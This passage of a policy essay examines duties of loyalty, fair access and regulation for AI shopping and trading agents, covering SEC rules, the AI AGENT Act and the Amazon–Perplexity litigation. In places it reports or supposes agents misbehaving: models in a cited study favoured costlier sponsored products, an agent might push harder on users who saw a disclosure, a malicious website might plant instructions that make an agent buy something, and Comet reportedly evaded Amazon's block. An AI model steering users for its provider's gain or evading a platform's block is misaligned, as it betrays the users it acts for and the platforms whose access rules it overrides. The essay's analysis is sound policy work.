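The platform's endorsement is a harder case because a badge like "Overall pick" may contain information about quality or may only reflect what the platform earns. An agent that trusts the badge would pass the platform's conflict of interest on to its user, even if the agent has no conflict itself. The Provider could test for this by comparing the delivered cost of what the agent buys with and without the badge.

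No US law imposes a general duty of best execution on shopping agents, but the Citadel Securities case shows how far an ordinary rule against misleading statements can reach. If a Provider advertises that its agent finds the best price, but the agent's log shows that it passed over cheaper suitable offers, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. That reasoning would not apply to a Provider that advertises only "help with your shopping," because it has not promised the best price.

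## Whether AI agents should owe their users loyalty

An agent can pass every test of its results and still serve its user badly. It might get a fair price on a share it should never have suggested, or find the cheapest headphones and then sell the user's request to an advertiser. A duty of loyalty would cover both cases, because the Provider would have to act in the user's interest throughout the job and not profit from undisclosed conflicts. Some financial firms already owe their customers a similar duty. Whether the Provider of a trading agent owes one depends largely on whether it must register as a broker or investment adviser.

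### Registering as a broker or an adviser

US law defines a broker as someone in the business of carrying out securities trades for others, and an investment adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. Both normally have to register. An adviser is a fiduciary and must put the client's interests before its own. A broker owes a weaker duty under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, and only when it recommends something to an ordinary investor.

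In the Ford example, the customer chose the stock, the amount and the trigger, so the AI company gave little or no advice, but it did help carry out a trade. Courts also look at how a firm earns its money, and payments that depend on trades are a strong sign that it is a broker. An AI company that charges $20 a month whether or not the customer trades can argue that it sells software. That argument would be much weaker if Robinhood paid the company 10 cents for each order.

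If the customer asks "what should I do with $500?" and the agent names a share that suits the customer's portfolio, the company looks more like an adviser. The law exempts publishers, and in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court applied that exemption to investment newsletters because they did not give personal advice. The exemption would be hard to apply to an answer based on one customer's portfolio. So the same company could look like a broker, an adviser or neither at different points in one conversation.

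Seven House Democrats wrote to the SEC on 23 June 2026, in a letter published by Representative Bill Foster's office (2026), to ask when an AI agent or its developer would have to register. They also asked whether the people behind such agents would have to act in the user's best interest, disclose conflicts and keep records, whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's own obligations, and whether Congress needs to give the SEC more power. They requested written answers by 31 July.

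The broker's obligations matter because the customer could be left without protection from either the broker or the AI company. Suppose an outside AI agent suggests that a Robinhood customer put $1,000 into options, and then places the order. If a Robinhood employee had made the suggestion, Regulation Best Interest would have applied. Robinhood says it does not recommend or supervise outside agents. If the SEC accepts that position, and the AI company is neither a broker nor an adviser, nobody owes the customer a duty about the suggestion.

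### The rule the SEC withdrew

The letter also urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in "predictive data analytics", meaning technology that brokers and advisers use to predict or influence what investors do. According to *Predictive Data Analytics in Retail Trading* (Cielak, 2026), a student note in the New York University Law Review, firms would have had to identify the conflicts that arose when they used such technology with investors, and then eliminate them or neutralise their effect, not just disclose them. Firms would also have had to test the technology regularly and keep records.

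Suppose a broker's app learns to send more prompts about options because options earn the broker ten times as much as shares. The broker could eliminate the conflict by charging the same for both, or neutralise it by training the app on a goal unrelated to revenue and checking that the app no longer favours options.

Critics, including Robinhood, Vanguard and SIFMA, objected that the proposal was too broad. Its definition of the technology covered language models and arguably spreadsheets and marketing emails. They said the cost of examining every tool would fall hardest on small firms, and that Regulation Best Interest and advisers' fiduciary duties already protected investors. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, predicted that small firms would give up useful technology.

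In June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal and several others, saying it did not intend to issue final rules and would have to start again if it returned to the subject. The change of administration probably explains the timing better than any single objection does, since Cielak links the pause in such rules to President Trump's deregulatory agenda.

The complaint about spreadsheets seems fair. But the proposal was also too narrow for AI agents, because it applied only to brokers and investment advisers. It would have covered the agents that Robinhood now builds into its own app. It would have covered an outside AI company only if that company had to register, and nobody has settled whether such companies do.

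### The Stanford argument

Genasci Smith and colleagues would settle it by statute. They want the firms that develop and deploy consumer agents to owe users a duty of loyalty whether or not those firms are brokers. (For Robinhood's built-in agents, OpenAI or Anthropic is the developer and Robinhood the deployer.)

The argument for a duty of loyalty starts from delegation. The user sets a goal, the agent decides how to reach it, and the firm behind the agent has commercial interests that may conflict with the user's. There is some evidence that language models will act on those interests. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) cites a study from the University of Washington and Princeton that gave models advertising incentives. In most cases the models recommended a sponsored product over an identical one, even though the sponsored product sometimes cost twice as much.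 The study is a good test of how models respond to such incentives, but it can't measure how often companies supply them.

Owens and Law, of the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, also quote Walmart's chief executive telling investors that shoppers who used the company's AI assistant spent about 35% more than those who did not. That figure is weaker evidence, because people with long shopping lists may be more likely to use an assistant.

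Genasci Smith and colleagues say that disclosure cannot fix the conflict, since it only helps people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative if they dislike what they read. An agent's user may never see the options the agent rejected. The agent may even accept a website's terms on the user's behalf, clicking through the page where the disclosure appears, so the user never reads it.

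They conclude that the law should regulate the conduct itself, as it does for lawyers. The duty would fall on firms, since software can't pay damages, and it also needs a statute. The common law already makes human agents loyal to the people they act for, and Owens and Law would hold AI agents to the same standard. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would do this without a statute, because an agency relationship requires the user to control the agent's actions directly, and users don't have that control over an AI company.

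The duty would consist of at least four obligations:

- The firm discloses any commercial relationship that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- The agent does not steer users towards the firm's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- The firm uses data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
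- The agent gets the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The data obligation is the most relevant to intermediaries that see user requests first. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare it with a lawyer's duty of loyalty, which a lawyer breaches by trading on a client's confidential information even if the client loses nothing. Under a similar rule, a regulator would not have to prove that an AI company's trading moved Ford's share price. The obligation would also cover a platform that designs its own jacket after studying shoppers' requests, even though those shoppers might welcome it.

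The word "materially" in the steering obligation leaves room for small abuses. Steering a user from a $200 pair of headphones to an equally suitable $240 pair probably qualifies as material. Steering a million users to a pair that costs $2 more may not qualify, although together they would pay an extra $2 million.

The proposal is also narrower than its examples suggest. The duty would apply only while an agent is acting for the user, so an AI company would owe it when its agent buys shares for a user but not when it writes a poem. Genasci Smith and colleagues model this on a 1974 pensions law, which makes a firm a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. They would begin with sectors that already have strict rules, such as health care and finance, so the duty would not initially cover Amazon's shopping agent, their main example of a conflict.

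### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed a duty that would cover shopping from the beginning. His office published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 (*Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) connects it to his 2019 ACCESS Act, which would also have let users designate someone to act for them online. Warner introduced the new bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. He is its only sponsor, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill to change there.

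Much of the bill would make large platforms open up to agents that users choose, and those agents would have duties in return. According to a one-page summary from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". Section 3(g) of the June draft, *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026), turns this into specific rules.

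| Duty in the June draft | Example |
|---|---|
| No benefit to the agent at the user's expense | The agent may not pick the $240 headphones because their seller pays more commission |
| No use of data beyond the task | The Provider may not use the request for advertising, profiling or sale |
| Reasonable care, skill and diligence | The agent should check the quantity before it orders 20 pairs |
| Records of its actions, on request | The user can find out when the agent placed an order, and where |
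| No passing on the job without the user's specific permission | A travel company's agent may take over a booking only if the user agrees and the same duties bind it |
| No waiver | Terms that let the Provider favour its partners have no effect |

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill as introduced also bans self-dealing and secondary commercial use of data, requires auditable records and prudent care, and does not allow the duties to be waived.

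The strictest part of the June draft is its ban on waivers, under which no contract or form of consent can weaken the duties. Financial advisers are fiduciaries, but they can usually keep a conflict of interest if they disclose it fully and the client gives informed consent. Genasci Smith and colleagues would also allow other uses of data with consent. The ban closes the gap left by *O'Hagan*, which might let an AI company avoid a fraud charge by telling users that it trades on their requests.

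The ban would also stop a willing user from letting a Provider train on their shopping requests in return for a lower price, at least if training counts as a "secondary commercial purpose", as it probably would. Because few people read terms of service, the ban still looks justified for advertising and trading. It is harder to justify for training, where some users do have a real preference and the harm to them is less obvious.

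The draft's central ban needs clearer wording. It applies to conduct that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", but the draft defines a custodial user agent as software, which earns no commission. A court would probably read the ban to include the Provider, which must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, but naming the Provider and its affiliates would remove the doubt.

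The records also contain too little to prove disloyalty. An agent has to record the actions it takes on the user's behalf, but it is unclear whether viewing an offer counts as an action. If an agent sees headphones for $181 and buys the same model for $199, a record of the purchase shows only the $199. The bill should therefore explicitly require a log of rejected offers.

The June draft's size threshold leaves out the Ford example. The draft defines a custodial user agent as one that a user authorises to deal with a large online platform, meaning one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. Robinhood had nearly 28 million customers when it opened to agents, so an agent that only trades there would have no duties under the draft. The same agent might acquire duties if the user also let it shop on Amazon, but it is unclear whether they would then extend to its trades.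 A threshold makes sense for access, since forcing small platforms to build connections for agents could be expensive. But a platform's size has no bearing on whether an agent is honest, so a threshold makes little sense for loyalty.

Commentators also disagree about whether the bill covers a platform's own agents. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the bill as assuming that agents come from third parties. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* reads the June draft as banning "double agents", so that Amazon would have to make Alexa act in the shopper's interest. The draft's text favours the second reading, because its definition does not exclude a platform's own agent and it lets the FTC set special terms for agents that platforms provide.

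### Explaining each prompt instead

Cielak thinks that requiring brokers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest goes too far, and would instead make them explain each prompt when the customer receives it. Prompts affect trading. Cielak cites research in which notifications about a 5% price move raised small investors' trading volume by about 25% over the next 15 minutes. In a UK regulator's experiment with 9,000 people, push notifications raised the number of trades by 11%.

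Under the proposal, a broker would list the seven factors that contributed most to a prompt, with a score for each. The scores would approximate Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a result among the factors that produced it. A factor's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that factor is added, taken over every possible order of adding the factors one at a time.

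Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance that a customer will respond to a prompt to buy a technology share. The estimate rises to 25% if the model's inputs include only that she buys when prices fall, to 15% if they include only that she reads technology news, and to 40% if they include both. Her buying habit adds 15 points when it is included first and 25 when it is included second, so its score is the average, 20. Her reading adds 5 or 15, so its score is 10. The two scores add up to the whole rise from 10% to 40%. With 20 factors there are more than a million combinations to check, which is why Cielak would accept estimates based on a sample.

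A customer might well pause before trading if she learned that the app was exploiting her habit of buying when prices fall. But Shapley values attribute a model's output to its inputs, and the broker's conflict of interest may not be one of them. If a broker trains its model to maximise revenue, the model will send options prompts to people who tend to buy options. The explanation would include the customer's history of buying options but omit that the broker earns far more from them. In Cielak's worked example, none of the seven factors is the broker's income. Cielak's approach would also need to state what the firm trained the model to achieve and what it earns if the customer agrees.

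Cielak's evidence on earlier disclosure rules is mixed. After a 2012 rule gave members of workplace pension plans a standard summary of fees, they moved money from expensive funds to cheaper ones. When the prices of corporate bond trades became public in 2002, trading costs fell. A later rule made brokers disclose their markup, the amount they add to the price, on some small bond trades. Those markups fell by only about 5%, or $5 on a $100 markup.

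Fewer than 1% of people shopping for software open the licence agreement. A public database of brokers' disciplinary records is less useful than it looks, because brokers can ask arbitrators to remove customer complaints and succeed 84% of the time.

The rules that worked gave people a price or fee that they, or professionals acting for them, could compare with others. A statement that an adviser has a conflict of interest is much harder to use, because the reader has to guess how far the conflict has distorted the advice.

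In a 2005 article, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested how well people discount advice from someone with a conflict of interest. Volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins that they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely gave them an estimate. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. Advisers paid for high guesses gave higher estimates, and their estimates rose further when the guessers were told about the payment. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough, so they earned less with disclosure than without it, while the advisers earned more.

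For example, suppose a jar contains $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24 and the guesser takes off $2, so the guess is $2 too high. With disclosure, the adviser says $28 and the guesser takes off $4, so the guess is $4 too high. The adviser may exaggerate more to make up for the expected discount, or may feel that exaggerating is more acceptable once the guesser has been warned.

The advisers in the experiment had no reputation to protect and no legal duty, so real advisers may behave better. An AI agent has no guilt that a disclosure could relieve, but the people who set its goals might feel freer to favour paying sellers once the terms mention commissions. An agent trained to increase sales could also learn to push harder on users who have seen a disclosure, if that is what it takes to sell to them. When an agent makes the purchase itself, the user receives no advice to be sceptical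 of.

Disclosure still seems necessary, because regulators and journalists can use it even if most users ignore it. Genasci Smith and colleagues make it the first obligation. But the evidence suggests that disclosure alone is not enough, particularly for agents that act without asking.

### Who would pay for a loyal agent

Advertising pays for many free online services. Davis Wright Tremaine expects duties like those in the bill to put pressure on companies that profile users to sell advertising, and to push Providers towards subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship. The June draft lets Providers charge users and does not ban advertisements, but it bans using a user's data for advertising. A Provider could probably show everyone the same advertisement, but perhaps could not show headphone advertisements to someone who has just asked for headphones, even though these would be far more valuable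 to advertisers.

How much a duty of loyalty would cost users depends on what they already lose to steering. In the earlier example, a Provider earned an extra $1,520 by steering 100 of 1,000 users to more expensive headphones, and those users spent an extra $4,000. The Provider could raise the same $1,520 by charging all 1,000 users $1.52 each, and as a group they would be $2,480 better off. But users would see the fee but not the steering, so a Provider that charged it would probably lose customers to one that steered. A loyal Provider may therefore struggle to compete, which is a good reason to bind every Provider by law.

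Conflicts of interest can also leave users better off. A small investor may lose 20 cents on a 100-share order because a wholesaler pays the broker, but save a $5 commission. A duty applied to each purchase separately would ban this arrangement, while one applied to the whole relationship would allow it. The June draft bans benefits "to the detriment of the user" without explaining which comparison to make. The whole relationship is the fairer basis in principle, but a Provider could then defend almost any steering by pointing to the free service. A workable compromise would allow payments at a uniform rate that the user can see, and ban any payment that changes what the agent chooses.

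### What "best interest" would require

Nobody can say exactly which headphones are in a person's best interest, so companies could reasonably object to a duty they can't define. Owens and Law reply that if AI companies cannot ensure that their agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to deploy them. This reply is too hasty, because a company that cannot guarantee loyalty in every conversation may still be able to show that payments rarely affect its agent's choices, which would be a large improvement.

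Loyalty is easier to test than quality. An auditor can remove the information about payments, as in the test proposed for routing reports, and see whether the agent's choice of headphones changes. The user's taste is the same in both runs, so the auditor doesn't have to define the "best" headphones, as a test of quality would require. Swapping the sellers' names might also expose a preference that the Provider had trained into the model.

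The June draft goes well beyond this and is more open to the complaint about vagueness. It bans an agent from managing a user's accounts in any way that will result in "any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user", yet almost every share purchase could lose money. Because no form of consent can limit the duties, a user who understands the risks and tells an agent to buy options may not be able to release it from responsibility for the harm. A cautious Provider might refuse such orders. The ban could instead cover only harm that the user did not knowingly choose, while users would still be unable to waive the rule against self-dealing.

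### Mistakes and small losses

Agents can also make mistakes without being disloyal. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide the loss among the user, the seller, the platform and the Provider. It also leaves these questions open when a malicious website slips the agent instructions that make it buy something.

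These are real omissions, but they mostly concern care rather than loyalty. Owens and Law mention a viral video in which a user wanted a $5 loaf of bread and the AI assistant's haggling resulted in a $400 one. The assistant was incompetent, but nothing suggests that anyone paid for it to fail. Congress could ban commissions that distort an agent's choices before deciding who should pay for mistakes like this one.

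However, a Provider could hide disloyalty by describing steering as an error. An auditor could check for this by looking at whom the errors benefit. Suppose the auditor finds 200 purchases where the agent chose a seller the user would not have wanted. If the errors had nothing to do with commissions, and half of the alternative sellers paid more than the one the user would have wanted, about 100 errors should have raised the Provider's income. Chance might move that figure by 14 or so in either direction. A count of 150 would need an explanation, which might be innocent, since sellers that pay high commissions may also be better at attracting agents.

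Private lawsuits are unlikely to expose such patterns. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users usually can't see a breach and that each loses little. A person who overpays by $40 has no reason to suspect it and would not hire a lawyer if they did. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want public enforcement, including a duty on firms to report serious incidents to the FTC. One example they give of a harmful incident is an agent that books a costly partner hotel. A Provider might report that booking if it resulted from a malfunction, but not if the Provider had intended the agent to favor partners.

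Under the June draft, the FTC would enforce the duties and could remove a Provider from its register. The draft has no provision for users to sue. Independent bodies could certify agents, and a certified agent would count as compliant unless someone showed otherwise. A certifier may not get most of its revenue from any single Provider or platform. But a certifier that earned a third of its income from each of three Providers would qualify, and it would have an obvious reason not to fail any of their agents.

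The draft's most useful answer to small losses is to make the FTC count each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine. In the headphones example, the Provider earns an extra $15.20 from each user it steers. If it expects a 10% chance of being caught, a fine of more than $152 per user would make the steering unprofitable. At a 1% chance, the fine would have to exceed $1,520. Requiring agents to log the offers they reject would probably raise the chance of detection at little cost, and would make even modest fines a deterrent.

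## Fair access to requests, platforms and data

A loyal agent can still get its user a bad deal if the cheapest shop never hears about the request or refuses to deal with the agent. Duties on the agent's Provider can't solve that, so some rules and proposals instead require firms to give others access. Sellers and trading firms want a chance to compete for each request, AI companies want large platforms to admit their agents, and rivals of dominant firms want data from past requests. Granting one kind of access can create other problems. For example, letting twenty shops bid for a jacket order may lower the price, but it also tells all of them what the shopper wants.

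### When a private venue must admit everyone

A dark pool can usually choose its customers. The main limit is the SEC's fair-access rule, Rule 301(b)(5), which applies stock by stock. If a dark pool handled at least 5% of a stock's average daily volume in four of the previous six months, it must write down its standards for admitting traders and apply them without unreasonable discrimination. It must also record everyone it admits, refuses or restricts, with reasons, and report those decisions to the SEC. The SEC set the threshold at 20% when it adopted the rule in 1998 and cut it to 5% in 2005.

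Few dark pools reach even 5%. The roughly 30 pools together handled under 18% of US share volume in 2025, an average of about 0.6% each. A pool can pass 5% in a thinly traded stock, but the rule exempts venues that, like many dark pools, hide customers' orders from outsiders and match them with each other at prices taken from the public quotes.

The exemption makes some sense, because keeping some traders out is part of the service a dark pool sells. A pension fund wants a venue without the firms that try to detect its orders. A trading firm that one pool refuses can try other pools or an exchange.

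A shop that an AI assistant refuses may have few other ways to reach that assistant's users, even if the assistant's market share is small. Suppose an assistant handles 3% of the country's headphone sales, which is below a 5% threshold, but its users buy nearly all their headphones through it. A shop outside its catalogue can't reach those users' requests through another assistant. A threshold for shopping should therefore depend on how many purchases the Provider handles (a million a year, say), not on its market share. The duties would take little work to meet, since a Provider that admits and refuses sellers presumably already has reasons it could write down.

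### The SEC's plan for retail auctions

Access to a venue doesn't guarantee access to each order. A retail broker sends a customer's order to one wholesaler, and no other firm can bid for it. In December 2022 the SEC proposed to change this with the Order Competition Rule. The rule would have required wholesalers to offer most small investors' orders in an auction open to other trading firms before filling them from their own accounts. Each auction would have lasted between a tenth and three-tenths of a second. The notice to bidders would have listed the stock, the direction, the size, any price limit and the name of the customer's broker. Orders of $200,000 or more would have been exempt, as would fractions of a share and orders that the wholesaler filled at the midpoint or better.

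The SEC estimated that small investors were paying about 0.0108% more than they would with full competition. That is about 2 cents on the $200 Ford order, and around $1.5 billion a year across all small investors.

The strongest objection concerned orders that lose money for the wholesaler. Suppose a wholesaler receives ten orders of the same size. It makes 1 cent a share on nine of them, in heavily traded stocks, and loses 4 cents a share on the tenth, in a small company. Its overall profit lets it give the tenth customer a decent price. If rivals can bid for each order separately, they will bid away most of the profit on the nine, and the wholesaler will have no reason to keep losing money on the tenth. People who buy large companies' shares would gain, but people who buy small companies' shares could lose. The total gain might still be positive, but the SEC's average doesn't show who gains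 and who loses.

Bidders who lose an auction also learn that an order exists. This hardly matters for an order of 20 shares, but it would matter more if thousands of agents built on the same model sent similar orders in the same minute. Losing bidders would then see a burst of notices, all in one direction, and could trade on that information.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with its proposal on predictive data analytics. It kept its amendments to Rule 605, so large brokers have to publish the prices their customers get but do not have to let more firms compete to offer better ones.

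### An auction for a jacket

An AI agent could run auctions much more easily than a stockbroker could, because the shopper can wait a minute and software can ask for the bids. How much the shopper gains depends on how many shops bid. Suppose the lowest price each shop would accept for a suitable jacket is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $150. The lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid, so shops have no reason to bid more than the lowest price they would accept. With n shops, the expected price is $100 + $50 × 2/(n + 1).

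| Shops bidding | Expected price | Shops that see the request and lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $133 | 1 |
| 5 | $117 | 4 |
| 10 | $109 | 9 |
| 20 | $105 | 19 |

Increasing the number of bidding shops from two to five saves the shopper about $17, while going from ten to twenty saves about $4 and doubles the number of shops that learn of the request. Five bidders might be a reasonable compromise for a jacket. Two bidders or none might be better for medicine, where the request itself is sensitive.

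The main privacy problem is that shops see a shopper's request even when they lose the auction. Online advertising auctions have the same problem, because firms that bid for a reader's attention receive details about the reader whether they win or not. A shop could join every jacket auction, bid $150 each time, and collect a live record of demand for the price of a few computers. The agent could drop sellers that bid often and almost never win, and its terms could ban sellers from storing requests they lost. The agent can also keep the shopper's name, budget and deadline out of the notice, for the same reasons that investors hide their orders.

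If only five shops can bid, someone has to choose them, and an agent that always invited the five that pay its Provider would appear to hold an auction without getting the benefits of one. A fair-access duty would address this by requiring the Provider to publish what a shop must do to qualify (reliable delivery, honest descriptions, an ordinary return policy) and then pick five qualifying shops at random for each request. With 40 qualifying shops, each would see about one request in eight.

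Amazon would be both auctioneer and bidder. If it saw the other shops' bids first, it could offer $119.99 against a best bid of $120, even if it would otherwise have bid $112. The shopper would pay about $8 more. Other shops would notice that they win only the sales Amazon doesn't want, and many would stop bidding. Amazon would therefore have to submit its own bid before opening the others.

A fair-access duty doesn't stop a Provider from charging for its work, as long as it charges qualifying sellers on the same published terms. Providers might object that the requests are their reward for building the assistant, but they could still earn money this way. A Provider would have to publish its admission standards, its fees, the number of shops it invites and how it chooses them. It would also have to send the regulator a record of the sellers it refused, and send each of those sellers a notice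 of the reasons. Live requests and losing bids would stay private.

### A right to bring your own agent

An auction is no use if the agent can't access the platform. The access provisions of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), in the June text from Senator Mark Warner's office, would give every user of a large online platform the right to appoint an outside agent that could shop, post or change account settings on the same terms as the user. Platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to maintain an interface for such agents on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms".

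Businesses that can count as platforms include AI services as well as shops, social networks and personal finance firms. An AI assistant with enough American customers would therefore have to admit other companies' agents too.

| Provision | What it requires | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent interface | If the platform connects its own agent, it must offer rival agents a functionally equivalent connection | Outside agents get no greater access than the user has |
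| Fees and usage limits | Both must be in reasonable proportion to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and the FTC can review them | The text does not say whether lost advertising is a cost |
| Security standards | The platform files them with the FTC, which publishes them | The platform writes them |
| Refusal | The platform tells the agent's Provider why, files a report that becomes public, and allows 14 days to fix the problem | The agent stays out in the meantime |
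| Appeal | The FTC can admit the agent if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's information did not support it | The FTC has no deadline for deciding |

The first row could limit the bill a lot. Suppose Alexa knows that Amazon plans to cut the price of a jacket on Friday, and tells the shopper to wait. Shoppers can't see that plan on the website. An equivalent interface would give rival agents the same information, but the limit on outside agents' rights covers the whole section, so it would probably take precedence over the interface requirement. Rival agents could then click buttons as well as Alexa does, but their advice would be worse.

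The fee rule is meant for agents that put a heavy load on a site. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. An agent that checks only once a minute makes 1,440 requests a day, so 100,000 users with such agents would generate 144 million. If each request costs the platform a thousandth of a cent, the total is $1,440 a day, or about 1.4 cents per user, which a cost-based fee could easily cover.

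Lost advertising could be much larger. If a typical shopper sees $2 worth of advertisements before each order and an agent ignores them, the platform might claim a fee of more than $2 per order. At that price, many users would probably go back to the platform's own agent. Excluding lost advertising from the fee seems right if the purpose is to let outside agents compete, but the platform would then have to earn the money elsewhere, perhaps by charging its sellers more. It still earns its margin or commission on whatever the agent buys.

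Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against a mandate in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web* (2026). He says it would override private contracts and make companies rebuild their systems before anyone has settled the technical standards. Unlike a human personal shopper, an agent can run in thousands of copies at once, and today's shopping sites are built for human speed.

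The bill's usage limits address the point about volume, but its timetable supports Rinehart's complaint about standards. Platforms would have to give rival Providers documentation for their interfaces within 120 days of the law's enactment. The FTC's rules for verifying agents and the government's technical standards would be due after 180 days. Some platforms would have to describe a connection and then rebuild it two months later. Moving the documentation deadline to, say, 120 days after the standards would fix this.

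Rinehart also notes that companies are already setting their own terms. eBay bans "buy-for-me" agents. Shopify, which runs online shops for many retailers, requires a human to review the purchase. Google worked with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart to develop a shared protocol for agent purchases. This suggests that most large retailers want agents' business, which weakens the case for a mandate on ordinary shops. This evidence is less relevant to a platform with its own agent to protect, which has a reason to refuse even when a connection costs little.

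Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, writes in Tech Policy Press that in 1968 the Federal Communications Commission made telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices to the network. The precedent is encouraging, although those devices couldn't spend the customer's money as AI agents can. Goodman also warns that the European Union has had trouble enforcing similar duties against Meta and Apple. The FTC, which would register agents and hear appeals, is also less independent than the bill may assume. A 2026 Supreme Court decision lets the president dismiss its commissioners, so a politically connected platform or AI company might get a more favorable hearing.

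For this kind of access, nearly all the publishing duties fall on platforms, which would disclose their fees, usage limits, security standards and refusals. Publishing refusals would be useful even if nobody appealed. If a platform cited "security" to refuse every rival agent but admitted its own, competition authorities could use the published refusals as evidence.

### Amazon, Perplexity and Meta's Muse

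Without such a law, disputes over access are going to court. Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It includes an agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for the user. Judge Milan Smith (2026) describes how it works in his 4 August opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The browser runs on the user's computer. The Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next step.

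Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Amazon set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered how the Assistant identifies itself. In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords, payment details and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon also said that Comet gave customers worse service, for example by not offering to add items to an existing delivery.

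Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge in San Francisco, who had called it a close case, ordered Perplexity to stop. An appeals court suspended the order, then cancelled it in August.

The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The court quoted a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and others explained that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. It concluded that the user enters Amazon's site, using the Assistant as a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity break in.

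The court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Amazon also argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges considered this harm more abstract than the harms in earlier cases. They also found it unclear how much shoppers would blame the Assistant for a worse experience, since the shoppers had chosen to use it.

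The ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in these two laws on the facts before the court. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable if it had more control over the Assistant. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate its site through its terms of service with users. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

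Amazon then turned from hacking law to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, on 20 September. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, also based on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling rests on the facts as the court then understood them.

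Perplexity did not have to accept Amazon's terms to build its browser, but its users accepted them when they opened their Amazon accounts. Amazon can cancel a user's account, but to win a claim against the AI company based on those terms, it would probably have to prove that the company had agreed to them itself or induced its users to break them. A shopper with ten years of orders and a paid membership loses much more from a cancelled account than the AI company does, so threatening shoppers may work better than suing AI companies.

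Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. An independent security test could quickly settle the dispute over passwords, but the one over identification is harder to resolve. Amazon's spokesperson said that such agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. At present, Amazon can easily block an agent that identifies itself, while one that hides may get in, so requiring identification is reasonable only if agents that comply get something in return.

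Rinehart summarises a proposal by the economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas to give users a right to use agents, provided the agents run in the user's own browser, act only at the user's direction, identify themselves and collect no more data than the purchase needs. The AI AGENT Act would do something similar through registration. Either rule would have to apply to Amazon as well, since its "Buy for Me" agent shops on other companies' websites.

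Giving outside agents access to Amazon does not make the shopper's request more private. When a shopper uses the Assistant, Amazon still sees the search, and Perplexity also receives pictures of the pages. The shopper therefore gains only if Perplexity serves them better than Amazon does.

### WhatsApp and the European order

In the European Union, competition law has already opened one platform to rival assistants. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, lets businesses connect their own systems to it to talk to customers. AI companies used this connection to offer chatbots such as ChatGPT inside WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose assistants from using the connection, and from 15 January 2026 only its own assistant, Meta AI, remained. In March it let the others back in for a fee.

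In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), published on 9 June, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 2025. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta dominates consumer messaging in Europe and abused that position by withdrawing a connection it had opened to others. It considered the fee for access equivalent to a ban. Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover if it does not comply.

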